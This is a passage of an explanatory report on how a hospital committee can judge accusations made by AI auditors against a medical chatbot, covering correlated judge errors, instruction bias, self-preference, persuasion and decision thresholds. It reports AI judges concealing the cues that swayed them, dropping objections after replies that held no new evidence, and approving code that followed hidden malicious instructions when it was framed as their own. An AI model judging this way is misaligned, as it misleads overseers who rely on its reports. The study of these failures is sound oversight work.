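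Newer models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The three models come from different companies and were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Combining frontier models with weaker ones lowered the correlation, and a mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. However, the panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models, so a more independent panel doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

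A group of auditors can also fail together even when the average correlation is low. When Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key to simulate such a group, the correlation between the judges' votes fell and the implied effective number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority's verdicts became less reliable.

Giving less weight to auditors that overlap may recover some of the lost information. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports that this method beat a simple majority vote with three AI judges. But Kohli found that standard reweighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they could set the weights using the correct answers.

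### When auditors share a false accusation

Ghanem and Al-Bander model missed faults. Their ρ measures whether reviewers overlook the same problems, and they acknowledge that the model has no term for false findings. The formula can describe false accusations too, under these conditions:

- ρ is the correlation between false alarms, measured on cases known to be sound.
- The auditors have similar false-positive rates, and each pair has a similar correlation.
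- They work in the test as they will in use. If they judged cases separately in the test but read one another's flags at the hospital, they will share more errors than the test showed.

Auditors' false alarms can be much more or less correlated than their missed faults. If two auditors use the same drug table and its maximum for one medicine is too low, both will wrongly flag the chatbot for the same safe doses; if the maximum is too high, both will miss the same dangerous ones. Kohli's figure covers wrong answers of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often auditors share false alarms.

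The effective number also doesn't give the probability that a joint accusation is true. To work that out, the committee needs to know how often both auditors would accuse a sound system. If each has a false-positive rate of *f*, both would do so with probability *f*² + ρ*f*(1 − *f*). Replacing *f* with their sensitivity gives the probability that both would catch a real fault.

In the table, a second auditor agrees with the auditor from the thousand-chatbot example. Both have a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The prior probability of a fault is 5%, and the correlation between the auditors is the same for faulty and sound systems.

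| Correlation of errors | Both accuse a faulty system | Both accuse a sound system | Likelihood ratio | Belief after both accuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 1% | 64 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 5.5% | 13 | 41% |
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 8 | 30% |

One accusation raises the probability that the fault exists to 30%. A second accusation raises it to 77% if the two are independent, but only to about 41% if their correlation is 0.5. A committee that wrongly assumed independence in the second case would think the fault likely when it was still more likely absent.

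Even a large number of AI agents can agree on a false finding. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to argue against reported flaws, unanimously endorsed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

Running the same auditor again is even weaker confirmation. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked AI models whether modules of hardware code met their specifications. Three of the models judged every module five times, with settings that allowed their answers to vary. All five verdicts agreed in 93–94% of cases, and taking the majority verdict did not improve accuracy. The models often rejected correct code because they misapplied a rule of the programming language or invented a requirement. If the hospital's auditor repeats its accusation five times,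 the committee learns little more than that the auditor is consistent.

### Three grades of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an auditor's independence on three separate scales from 0 to 3, instead of making the usual yes-or-no judgment. The scales cover who controls the auditor, what components it shares with the audited system, and who could have altered its evidence.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares with the audited system | Who could have altered its evidence |
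|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model version, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The system itself, since the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or the provider that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited one pays | At most a cloud host; the model family, vendor and tools are different | Nobody can change a record unnoticed once it is signed and witnessed, but the provider could invent one beforehand |
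| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays it and can enforce access | No AI component, and it gets its data by a separate route | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware that produces the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose the developer pays an outside firm to audit the hospital's chatbot. The firm's AI auditor runs on another version of the chatbot's model and reads the developer's ordinary logs. The audit's grades are 2, 1 and 1, so its overall grade is 1. If the firm won't say which model it uses, the grade for shared components can't be higher than 1.

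Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an audit's overall grade should be the lowest of its three grades, because one weakness is enough to ruin an audit. A regulator's auditor will still miss faults if it shares the chatbot's blind spots, and a completely different model can't detect a fault that somebody deleted from the log. But taking the minimum discards information, since the levels on the three scales are not equivalent. In their numerical model, audits with an overall grade of 1 catch between 0% and 52% of missed faults in the worst case. They therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

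In the same model, an in-house team with a different vendor's AI and well-protected records catches 51.6% in the worst case, while an outside firm using the audited system's own model family catches 8.9%. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs themselves and warn against reading the results as detection rates for real systems. The comparison is still a reasonable argument against assuming that an external auditor is independent.

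High grades don't show that the evidence is complete. A log can be genuine, signed and impossible to alter, and still omit the end of every long conversation because the recording software stopped at a size limit. If the chatbot gave a warning after the recording stopped, the hospital's auditor could easily accuse it of giving a dose without one. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to include whether the recording finished, what it covers and what it leaves out.

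Sharing components with the chatbot mainly makes an auditor less reliable when it reports no problems. An auditor built on the chatbot's own model may miss a wrong dose because it is prone to the same error. If that auditor does report a problem, the shared model is probably not a reason to discount the finding. To decide how much weight to give agreement between two auditors, the committee should use the same list of models, tools and data sources to compare the auditors with each other rather than with the chatbot.

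### Three checks for the committee

**The auditor should get the raw evidence first.** For each conversation, that is the full transcript and the relevant parts of the patient's record, without complaints, severity labels or other auditors' flags. The instructions should say that the conversation may contain no fault and that "none" is an acceptable answer. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) similarly checks automated red-teaming tools by having a second AI judge rule on each answer without seeing the tools' verdicts.

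Once the auditor has recorded its verdict, the committee can show it the other conclusions and ask again. The auditor can then use any good hint they contain, and its first verdict stays on record as independent evidence. The committee can also measure how much a complaint alone changes the auditor's verdicts. The pharmacist picks 100 safe conversations, and a computer attaches an invented complaint to a random half. If the auditor flags one of the 50 conversations without a complaint and 20 of the 50 with one, its agreement with a real complaint is very little evidence that the complaint is right.

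**The second opinion should come from a different model family.** In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an AI model. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. The gain may not come from the difference between the models, because two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair. A cheaper outside model was no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Song counted errors found, so the comparison doesn't show that a second model reduces false accusations. Errors are also correlated between models from different companies, so the committee should treat a new model family as a modest improvement.

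The second model also needs its own source of facts. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an AI system checked answers about heart disease, and a different, stronger model judged the same claims again. Both models read the same passages from the guidelines, so if a search had returned the wrong passage, both could have made the same mistake. At the hospital, one auditor could use the drug table and the other the manufacturer's leaflet.

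**It helps to add one test that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgment.** This could be the program that checks doses against a drug table, or the pharmacist could read the conversation without seeing any auditor's verdict. In the cardiology study, a clinician reviewed 100 claims without being shown that the AI checker had accepted them, so that its verdict would not influence the clinician's opinion.

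Mechanical tests can also flag faults that don't exist. Mahmud used simulation to decide which hardware modules were faulty, then found that six of the 120 modules labelled faulty worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. The pharmacist's sample should include conversations on which every AI auditor agrees, because comparing their findings won't reveal a mistake they all make.

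## Testing an AI auditor for bias and reading its manner

An AI auditor can reach its findings independently and still be too ready to accuse. Suppose the hospital learns that the rival company ran the auditor that flagged the 400 conversations, and that its report calls the chatbot "a menace to patients". If a person had written that, the committee would consider the writer's motive and temper. But this auditor has no salary, and its harsh tone may come from an instruction.

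Whether AI systems can have motives in the human sense is an open question, and the committee doesn't have to answer it. A human auditor's motive matters because it may change what the auditor reports. With an AI auditor, the committee can measure such changes directly, by altering one thing at a time and seeing whether the verdicts on the same conversations change. An auditor is slanted if its verdicts shift in one direction for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Slant can come from:

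- the instructions the auditor receives
- the interests of its operator, who chooses the model and the instructions and decides which runs to publish
- its training, which rewarded some kinds of answer more than others
- a preference for its own outputs or for models from the same maker

### Telling an auditor to find problems

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested eight AI models on 435 pieces of code with a security flaw and 435 counterparts without one. The neutral instruction was to decide whether the code was safe or vulnerable. A more hostile one was to "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines". The table shows the results for four of the models.

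| Model | Sensitivity, neutral | Sensitivity, hostile | False-positive rate, neutral | False-positive rate, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33% | 65% | 28% | 64% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 39% | 76% | 38% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 | 52% | 68% | 49% | 64% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 82% | 92% | 83% | 96% |

Under the hostile instruction, DeepSeek V3.1 caught twice as many flaws but wrongly flagged more than twice as many sound pieces of code. The likelihood ratio of its flags fell from about 1.2, which is very weak evidence of a flaw, to 1.0, which is no evidence. The false-positive rate of GPT-5.2, a stronger model, rose from 86% to 93%.

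Shahriar and colleagues also varied what they told the models about the code's author and about earlier checks. Across these changes, each extra percentage point of sensitivity came with about one extra point of false positives. The wording made the models more likely to report flaws, but no better at telling flawed code from sound code. In the source model, this means a higher *a* with the same *r*.

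The test was hard, and about half of the accusations were wrong even under the neutral instruction. An auditor better at the task might gain more from being told to look for problems.

Friendly wording in the instructions can make an AI auditor miss faults. When the instructions mentioned that recognising safe code prevents delays from false alarms, the models' sensitivity was 25 points lower on average than under the neutral instruction. An operator who wants a clean report could therefore get one by adding a true, harmless-sounding sentence.

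More detailed instructions can also make an auditor harsher. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that when the older model GPT-4o was given more detailed instructions on one set of tasks, the number of faulty programs it accepted fell from 19 to zero, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451.

The length of an auditor's instructions doesn't reliably predict its false-positive rate. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI models looked for errors in astrophysics papers, including copies with no planted errors. On those copies, their false-positive rates were 1–9% with a 27-word prompt, 17–27% with a 471-word prompt and 3–6% with a 5,946-word prompt. On machine-learning papers, the two longer prompts gave similar rates. The committee should read the auditor's instructions, but it has to test the auditor to learn how they affect its findings.

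### Why the auditor's reasons don't reveal its slant

Someone who runs an auditor under ten sets of instructions can publish only the result that suits them, whether that is the harshest for a rival or the mildest for the developer. An operator can also affect the verdict by mentioning what depends on it. *Context Over Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI judges assessed the same 1,520 responses with and without a sentence about the consequences of the verdict. The sentence made the judges more lenient, but they did not mention it in their reasoning.

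In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges tended to prefer answers labeled with a recent date or an expert's name, but almost never acknowledged these labels in their explanations. An AI auditor's written reasons can help the committee check a particular fault. But if the auditor doesn't mention the rival, that is hardly evidence that the rival's involvement made no difference.

### Whether AI judges favour their own outputs

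Researchers have mostly studied self-preference in AI judges that score answers or choose between them. If a judge prefers its own answers, those answers may be better, so a fair test has to separate bias from quality.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a judge was to choose its own wrong or inferior answer over a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model and measured again. They count only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

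On one reading test, a small Llama model was bad at spotting poor answers, whoever had written them. It gave its own inferior answers an average 33.5% chance of winning, which looks like bias, but it gave other models' inferior answers a chance 7.6 points higher. Across repeats of four earlier studies, this kind of uncertainty about answer quality accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Some models still showed bias, including Gemma 2 9B, which favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points on one test. These were mostly models from 2024.

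Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Each of ten models repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then scored its own and the other models' selections from 1 to 7. The models wrote no stories, so they could not recognise their own prose when judging.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than others' when they did not know who had made them. After the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, the average difference was 0.003 points. The researchers then labelled selections as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Whether or not it was true, the "own" label raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points, depending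 on what the judge was rating.

An auditor's judgment can also depend on where the work appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to judge code and computer actions, presented either as new material from a user or as something the models had just produced. In one coding test, a model rated a working solution above a failing one 99% of the time when the code was presented as new, and 89% of the time when it judged the code in the same response in which it wrote it. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files when the code appeared as their own work.

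Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written the code did not cause this bias, which seems to conflict with Chae and colleagues' results. The tasks may explain the difference, because a label probably influences judgments of taste more than judgments of whether code works. To be safe, the hospital should remove the labels and give the auditor each transcript in a new conversation. It should not ask the chatbot to audit an answer it has just given.

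### Whether AI judges favour models from the same family

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of models that anyone can download. Each judge compared pairs of answers it had not written. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 points. All four judges favored their own family's answers, by margins ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7.

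Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other answers gives a misleading measure of this bias, because the answers differ in quality. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than the others, while the Yi judge supported Yi's slightly less than the others. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers compared different judges on the same family's answers, the Qwen and Yi judges each favored their own family's answers by 7.6 points.

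Training may be part of the cause. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to it, and allowing for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also reports that data from the later stages of training and the style of the answers can influence a judge's preference for its own work. Removing the developer's name therefore may not remove the bias, because the chatbot's style can still be familiar to the auditor.

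Other results are mixed. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges favoured their own model families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers more harshly. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports small effects that depended on the trait being rated.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compares newer judges and finds that they don't consistently favor models from their own family. On one measure, the GPT-5.4 judge gave its own model's descriptions 0.48, while the Gemini 3.1 judge gave the same descriptions 0.58. The GPT judge was stricter with most models, including its own, so a reader who saw only its low scores for Gemini could have mistaken that strictness for bias against a competitor's model.

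A same-family preference of a few points would rarely explain an accusation of a sixfold overdose, but it could determine whether a vague answer counts as dangerous. If the rival's auditor runs on the same model family as the rival's product, the committee can have that auditor and one from another family assess the same anonymous transcripts from both companies' chatbots. It can then check whether the rival's auditor finds a larger gap between the two products than the other auditor does. These studies measured scores and preferences, so they don't show how much family bias raises the rate of false accusations.

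### Tone, fluency and persuasion

An AI auditor's tone is weak evidence of how it did its work, because an operator can change the tone with a line of instruction. *SLMJury* (2026) gives example instructions for strict and lenient judges. The strict judge is told to act as a highly critical academic reviewer and lower the score if uncertain, while the lenient judge is told to act as a supportive teacher, give partial credit and reward effort.

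A person's anger may at least be a reaction to a real event, but an AI auditor's angry words may come from a request to sound severe, which could leave its verdicts unchanged. An instruction to lower the score when uncertain can change the verdict even if the prose stays calm. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a judge that became harsher, though the model was the same, because researchers told it to choose the lower score when two seemed equally justified. The committee should ask for the auditor's instructions and look for such scoring rules, which matter more than a request for strong language.

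A reviewer can also explain a bad judgment fluently. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), AI reviewers checked other models' solutions to maths problems. One reviewer rejected the correct answer of 17 with a confident argument about triangles and circles, and the model that had given it changed its answer to 7. The weakest reviewer often restated a solution in polished language and declared it correct without checking it.

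AI arguments can be very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In one, AI systems and elite human debaters tried to change people's views on British policy. On a 0-to-100 scale, the AI systems changed agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes.

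The advantage seems to have come from the amount of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

These conversations suggest that an auditor can persuade a committee by the number of points it makes, before members have checked any of them. The conversations were about policy, so they don't show how often an AI auditor could persuade a committee of a false technical claim. The hospital could ask for the ten most serious findings first, with one transcript and a short explanation for each. If members question the auditor in a live chat, they should check its answers before changing their estimates.

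### Verdicts that change after the developer replies

AI auditors can also be too easy to persuade. Krishnan's 2026 simulation, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, used 150 borderline cases in which an AI system requested approval for a decision but lacked some of the evidence the rules required. An AI auditor gave a first verdict, and in most versions the other system could then reply. In about one case in eight, the auditor changed an unfavourable verdict to a favourable one, often with caveats, although the reply contained no new evidence.

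In the 25 cases without a reply, the auditor never wrongly approved the decision. This comparison group is small, and a true wrong-approval rate of 12% would still produce none in 25 cases about 4% of the time. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish as evidence reduced wrong approvals from 12% to 4% of cases.

If the hospital's auditor withdraws a finding after hearing from the developer, the committee should therefore also check the withdrawal. Krishnan suggests a rule that an auditor may drop an objection only if the auditor either receives evidence that answers it or explains why it no longer matters. He adds that applying the rule too strictly could block reasonable corrections, because a new explanation of old evidence can be right.

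Suppose the developer persuades the auditor that a large dose was safe because the patient was in intensive care. The pharmacist can check whether the patient was there. The committee can also give a fresh copy of the auditor the transcript and the patient's location, but not the developer's argument. If the fresh copy still flags the dose, the developer's wording may have changed the first verdict more than the fact did.

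### Running the same auditor again

The committee can repeat an AI audit of the same file under different conditions and compare the results, because the AI can start again with no memory of its earlier answer. A human auditor who rereads the file remembers the first verdict and may want to defend it.

The committee first replaces the names of the developer, the chatbot and the rival with codes, and deletes earlier flags and comments. It then writes three versions of the auditor's instructions. In the hostile version, the committee tells the auditor that the chatbot is suspected of harming patients and asks it to find the dangerous advice. In the neutral version, the committee asks whether the conversation contains dangerous advice and says that there may be none. In the friendly version, the committee asks the auditor to confirm that the chatbot followed the hospital's rules and to note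 any exception. All three versions use the same definition of dangerous advice and the same report form, so that they differ only in attitude.

Each run needs a new conversation, with the same model version and settings as the original audit. If the auditor compares two answers, the committee should also swap their order, because Awuni and colleagues found that swapping reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs.

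Several runs are necessary because verdicts may vary by chance. Suppose the auditor flags a conversation in five of five hostile runs and one of five neutral runs. If the instruction made no difference, a gap that large would occur only about 5% of the time. A gap of four against two would occur about half the time, so the committee would need more runs before drawing any conclusion from it.

The pharmacist has checked 50 of the 400 flags and confirmed 10. The committee now runs the auditor on those 50 conversations five times under each instruction, for 750 runs in all. It counts a conversation as flagged under an instruction if at least three of the five runs flag it. The results below are invented.

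| Instructions under which the auditor flagged the conversation | Conversations | Confirmed by the pharmacist | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, neutral and hostile | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Neutral and hostile only | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Hostile only | 28 | 1 | 4% |
| None of the three | 5 | 0 | 0% |

Before the test, any unchecked flag had about a 20% chance of being right. If a flag appears only under hostile instructions, that chance falls to about 4% (95% interval, 0.1% to 18%), because the auditor saw the same conversation under two other instructions and reported no fault. If a flag appears even under the friendly instruction, the chance rises to about 73% (interval, 39% to 94%).

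The hostile instruction may have made the auditor invent a problem or notice a real one that it otherwise overlooked. To help tell which, the committee can compare the five hostile runs. If the auditor complains about the dose in one run, a missing warning in another and the chatbot's tone in a third, the instruction is probably producing the complaints. If the auditor cites the same sentence recommending 6 grams of a drug in all five runs, the pharmacist should look up the dose.

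An AI auditor's reasons need checking even when its verdict is right. Shahriar and colleagues examined nine flawed pieces of code that GPT-5.2 flagged only when told that a senior security engineer had written them. The model identified the real flaw in two, identified part of it in two more, and was clearly wrong about it in the other five.

The committee can now sort the 350 unchecked flags by running each one 15 times. If they follow the same pattern, about 77 will appear under all three instructions and 196 only under the hostile one. The pharmacist should check the 77 first and leave the 196 until later, but not discard them. About seven of the 196, or roughly 4%, would still be dangerous conversations, and at the costs assumed earlier, any flag with more than a 2% chance of being right was worth checking.

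A separate test can show whether the developer's name affects the auditor's verdicts. The committee puts the developer's name on a random half of the transcripts and the rival's name on the rest, then swaps them and repeats the runs. It should compare the verdicts conversation by conversation, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average. When Shahriar and colleagues changed the description of the code's author, Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall detection rate barely changed. But the model flagged 12 pieces of flawed code only when the author was described as a junior developer, and 15 others only when the author was described as a senior engineer.

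These tests can't reveal a mistake that the auditor makes under every instruction. In the invented results, three of the 11 flags that the auditor raised under all three instructions were false alarms, perhaps because it misread the same abbreviation each time.

The committee can repeat the original audit only if the rival that ran it provides the model version, settings and full instructions. If the rival refuses, the committee can run its own auditor on the logs with a neutral instruction. Until then, it should treat the rival's unchecked flags as the product of hostile instructions, since it has no evidence that other instructions would produce them.

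## Acting on a finding that is still disputed

Suppose a thorough test of the chatbot will take a week, and the developer denies that it has a fault. Patients in the hospital's trial are still asking it about their medicines, so the committee has to decide what to do in the meantime. How sure the committee needs to be that the fault is real depends on the action it is considering.

### How probable the fault must be

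Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real. If the committee acts and the finding is false, it pays a cost *C*, such as the trouble of switching off answers about doses for nothing. If it doesn't act and the finding is true, it suffers a loss *L*, which is the harm that acting would have prevented, less the cost of acting. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*C* and the expected cost of not acting is *pL*. Acting is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

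*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If a needless block on dosing questions does 1 unit of harm and a week of dangerous answers does *L* = 9 units, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The committee gave the hostile auditor's unchecked accusation a 33% chance of being true, so it should have the developer block dosing questions for the week, even though it thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to be sound as faulty. The units are guesses, but any *L* from 4 to 19 leads to the same decision, because the threshold is then between 20% and 5%.

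A public statement that the chatbot is dangerous requires more confidence in the finding. If the statement is false, it damages the developer, may bring a lawsuit and scares patients away from a useful product, and a retraction will not undo all of that, so *C* might be 8. *L* is smaller than before, perhaps 2, because the block already protects the hospital's own patients and waiting only delays the warning to other hospitals. With these values, the threshold is 80%.

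The table compares these two acts, and cancelling the purchase, which falls between them, with the committee's belief at three points. It uses the beliefs for the hostile auditor before and after the pharmacist's check.

| Act | *C* | *L* | Belief needed | Accusation only (33%) | Check confirms the fault (90%) | Check finds nothing (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block dosing questions for a week | 1 | 9 | 10% | Act | Act | Lift the block |
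| Cancel the purchase | 5 | 5 | 50% | Wait | Act | Don't act |
| Declare the chatbot dangerous in public | 8 | 2 | 80% | Wait | Act | Don't act |

Doctors face a similar choice when they suspect a disease and could treat it, test for it or do neither. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. If the probability is below the lower threshold, the doctor should do neither. If it is between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat. If it is above the higher threshold, the doctor should treat without testing.

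Suppose a test adds a loss of 0.05 units, misses a real fault 10% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The expected loss from testing and following the result is 0.05 + 0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*). This is lower than the expected loss from doing nothing when *p* is above about 1%, and lower than that from blocking the questions without a test when *p* is below about 49%. At 33%, the committee should therefore test. But the calculation assumes that the result arrives before anyone gets hurt. Until then, the 10% threshold still applies, and 33% is above it, so the committee should block the questions while it runs the test.

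### Whether any accuser can force the committee to act

A threshold of 10% looks easy to exploit. A rival could keep the dosing feature switched off permanently by making a new accusation every week. It could also describe the harm as more severe, since a higher *L* lowers the threshold. If the loss were 999 times the cost, a probability of 0.1% would be enough to justify switching the feature off.

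The committee can prevent the exaggeration by making its own estimate of *L*. The danger of a paracetamol overdose depends on the dose and the patient, and the pharmacist can judge that without relying on how the auditor describes it.

An accusation also justifies action only to the extent that it changes belief. If another fault has a prior of 5%, an accusation from an auditor that accuses every chatbot leaves the probability at 5%, below the threshold. The hostile auditor, whose accusations have a likelihood ratio of 2, raises it to 9.5%, just below the threshold, while the neutral auditor's ratio of 3 raises it to about 14%. In the dosing example, the auditor drew attention to the need to block dosing questions, but the prior was already 20%, so given these costs the committee should have blocked them before anyone complained.

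Repeated false accusations have less and less effect if the committee keeps track of them. In the source model, one accusation that the pharmacist's check fails to confirm cuts the committee's trust in the hostile auditor from 50% to about 2.5%. The auditor's next accusation then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.03, so it barely changes the committee's beliefs. Trust should fall more slowly in practice, because even reliable auditors make mistakes.

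When an accusation is quick and easy to test, an auditor with no track record can do only limited damage by making a false one. The committee can refuse to block dosing answers unless the auditor supplies the exact prompts, and can set the block to expire when the test ends. If the accusation is false, the hospital has run one test and gone a few days without dosing answers. This protection is weaker for restricted observations, which may take months to check. If an auditor alleges that the developer removed a step from its safety training, the committee should look for a harmful answer that the missing step would cause, and test for that.

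### The developer's reply

The developer has an interest in the outcome, so the committee should treat its reply the same way it treated the accusation. It should sort the claims, ask for the evidence behind each and allow for the developer's interest. "We tested this and found nothing" needs the same supporting details as the auditor's count of failures. If the developer would deny any fault, its denial carries no information, but an admission from it is strong evidence.

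The developer should see the findings before the public does. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that evaluators will share their full private findings with the developer's relevant staff before publication. It suggests that evaluators could publish unresolved disagreements alongside the findings. Readers can then see what the developer disputes, and the auditor doesn't have to soften a conclusion to reach agreement. If an AI auditor withdraws a finding at this stage, the committee should check the withdrawal too.

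The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), an auditor that works for Congress, tested the safeguards of four chatbots in spring 2026 and published the results in November. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured a single point in time, had too few trials for statistical significance and could not rank the chatbots. In its reply, OpenAI asked which details had come from ChatGPT and which from elsewhere, and GAO pointed to further information in its methodology. These are proper objections because each concerns something in the report that a reader can look at.

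OpenAI also repeated the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, the newer model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, but the report did not independently verify OpenAI's test. GAO withheld its prompts to prevent misuse, so most readers can't repeat the test, but GAO could still share them with another evaluator in confidence.

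Even if OpenAI's result is right, it concerns a different model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluator examined, and that an updated model needs a new review. Under this rule, auditors also can't assume that the new version has the old fault.

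Developers often object that a test was too small, and the committee should then ask who limited the test. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

Once the committee has both sides' claims, it should ask each side in writing which observation would change its mind. In the paracetamol case, the auditor counted dangerous doses in 7 of 20 attempts, which implies a failure rate of at least about 15%. If the developer insists that the rate is no higher than 1%, an outside laboratory could run the same prompt 100 times on the version that the auditor used, with a scoring rule that both sides have accepted. The chance of five or more dangerous answers is below 1 in 250 if the developer is right, and the chance of fewer than five is below 1 in 2,000 if the true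 rate is 15% or more. Both sides can therefore agree beforehand that five or more dangerous answers will settle the matter in the auditor's favour, which would make it hard for either to dispute the result afterwards.

### Amazon and the facial analysis audit

Nobody agreed on such a test in 2019, when Amazon contested an audit of Rekognition, its image-analysis service. In *Actionable Auditing*, Buolamwini and Raji (2019) had run photographs of parliamentarians through several commercial services and measured how often each misidentified a person's gender. Rekognition was wrong about roughly 31% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

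Amazon's main objection was that the audit had not tested face matching, which police were using Rekognition to do. Wood (2019), responding for Amazon in *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*, called the paper misleading because it used facial analysis as a proxy for facial recognition. Facial analysis predicts features such as gender or age from one photograph, while facial recognition decides whether two photographs show the same person. The think tank ITIF agreed, saying in *Note to Press* (2019) that the two were as different as "apple trees and apple sauce".

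The objection is right about what the audit measured. A police force cannot infer from an error rate for gender how often the software will match a suspect to the wrong person. But the objection does not undermine the 31% figure. Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing* reports that Amazon also announced no false positives in its own testing. That testing covered face matching, so by Amazon's own distinction it could not refute a finding about gender.

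A group of researchers including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio defended the audit that April. They argued that bias in one kind of system is "cause for concern" in the other, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019). This is a reasonable argument for assigning a higher probability to Rekognition also matching some groups less accurately, but the error rate can't be inferred from it.

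Amazon also argued in its defence that police should accept only matches that the software gave a confidence of at least 99%. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* quotes a sheriff's office in Washington County that neither set nor used a confidence threshold. For that customer, at least, Amazon's results at the recommended setting did not describe how officers used the product. Buolamwini also replied that even accurate facial recognition can be abused. That may be a good reason to restrict the technology, but it does not affect whether the audit's figures were correct.

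Amazon also said it had updated the software since the audit. Anyone with the original photographs and both versions could have tested whether the update had removed the gap.

In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 face-matching algorithms from 99 developers. Many of the algorithms made more false matches for some demographic groups than for others, which supported the researchers' general argument that concerns about facial analysis also apply to facial recognition. But Amazon had not submitted Rekognition, so NIST could not establish whether it had the problem. NIST had also tested matching rather than facial analysis, so its results neither confirmed nor refuted the 31% figure.

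People had to act before any of this was known. Buolamwini (2019) cited the audits in written testimony to the US Congress that May, while Amazon was still disputing the latest one. A police force could have adopted the 99% threshold without deciding who was right. Amazon itself recommended that setting, and although officers would have missed some true matches, a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

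### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

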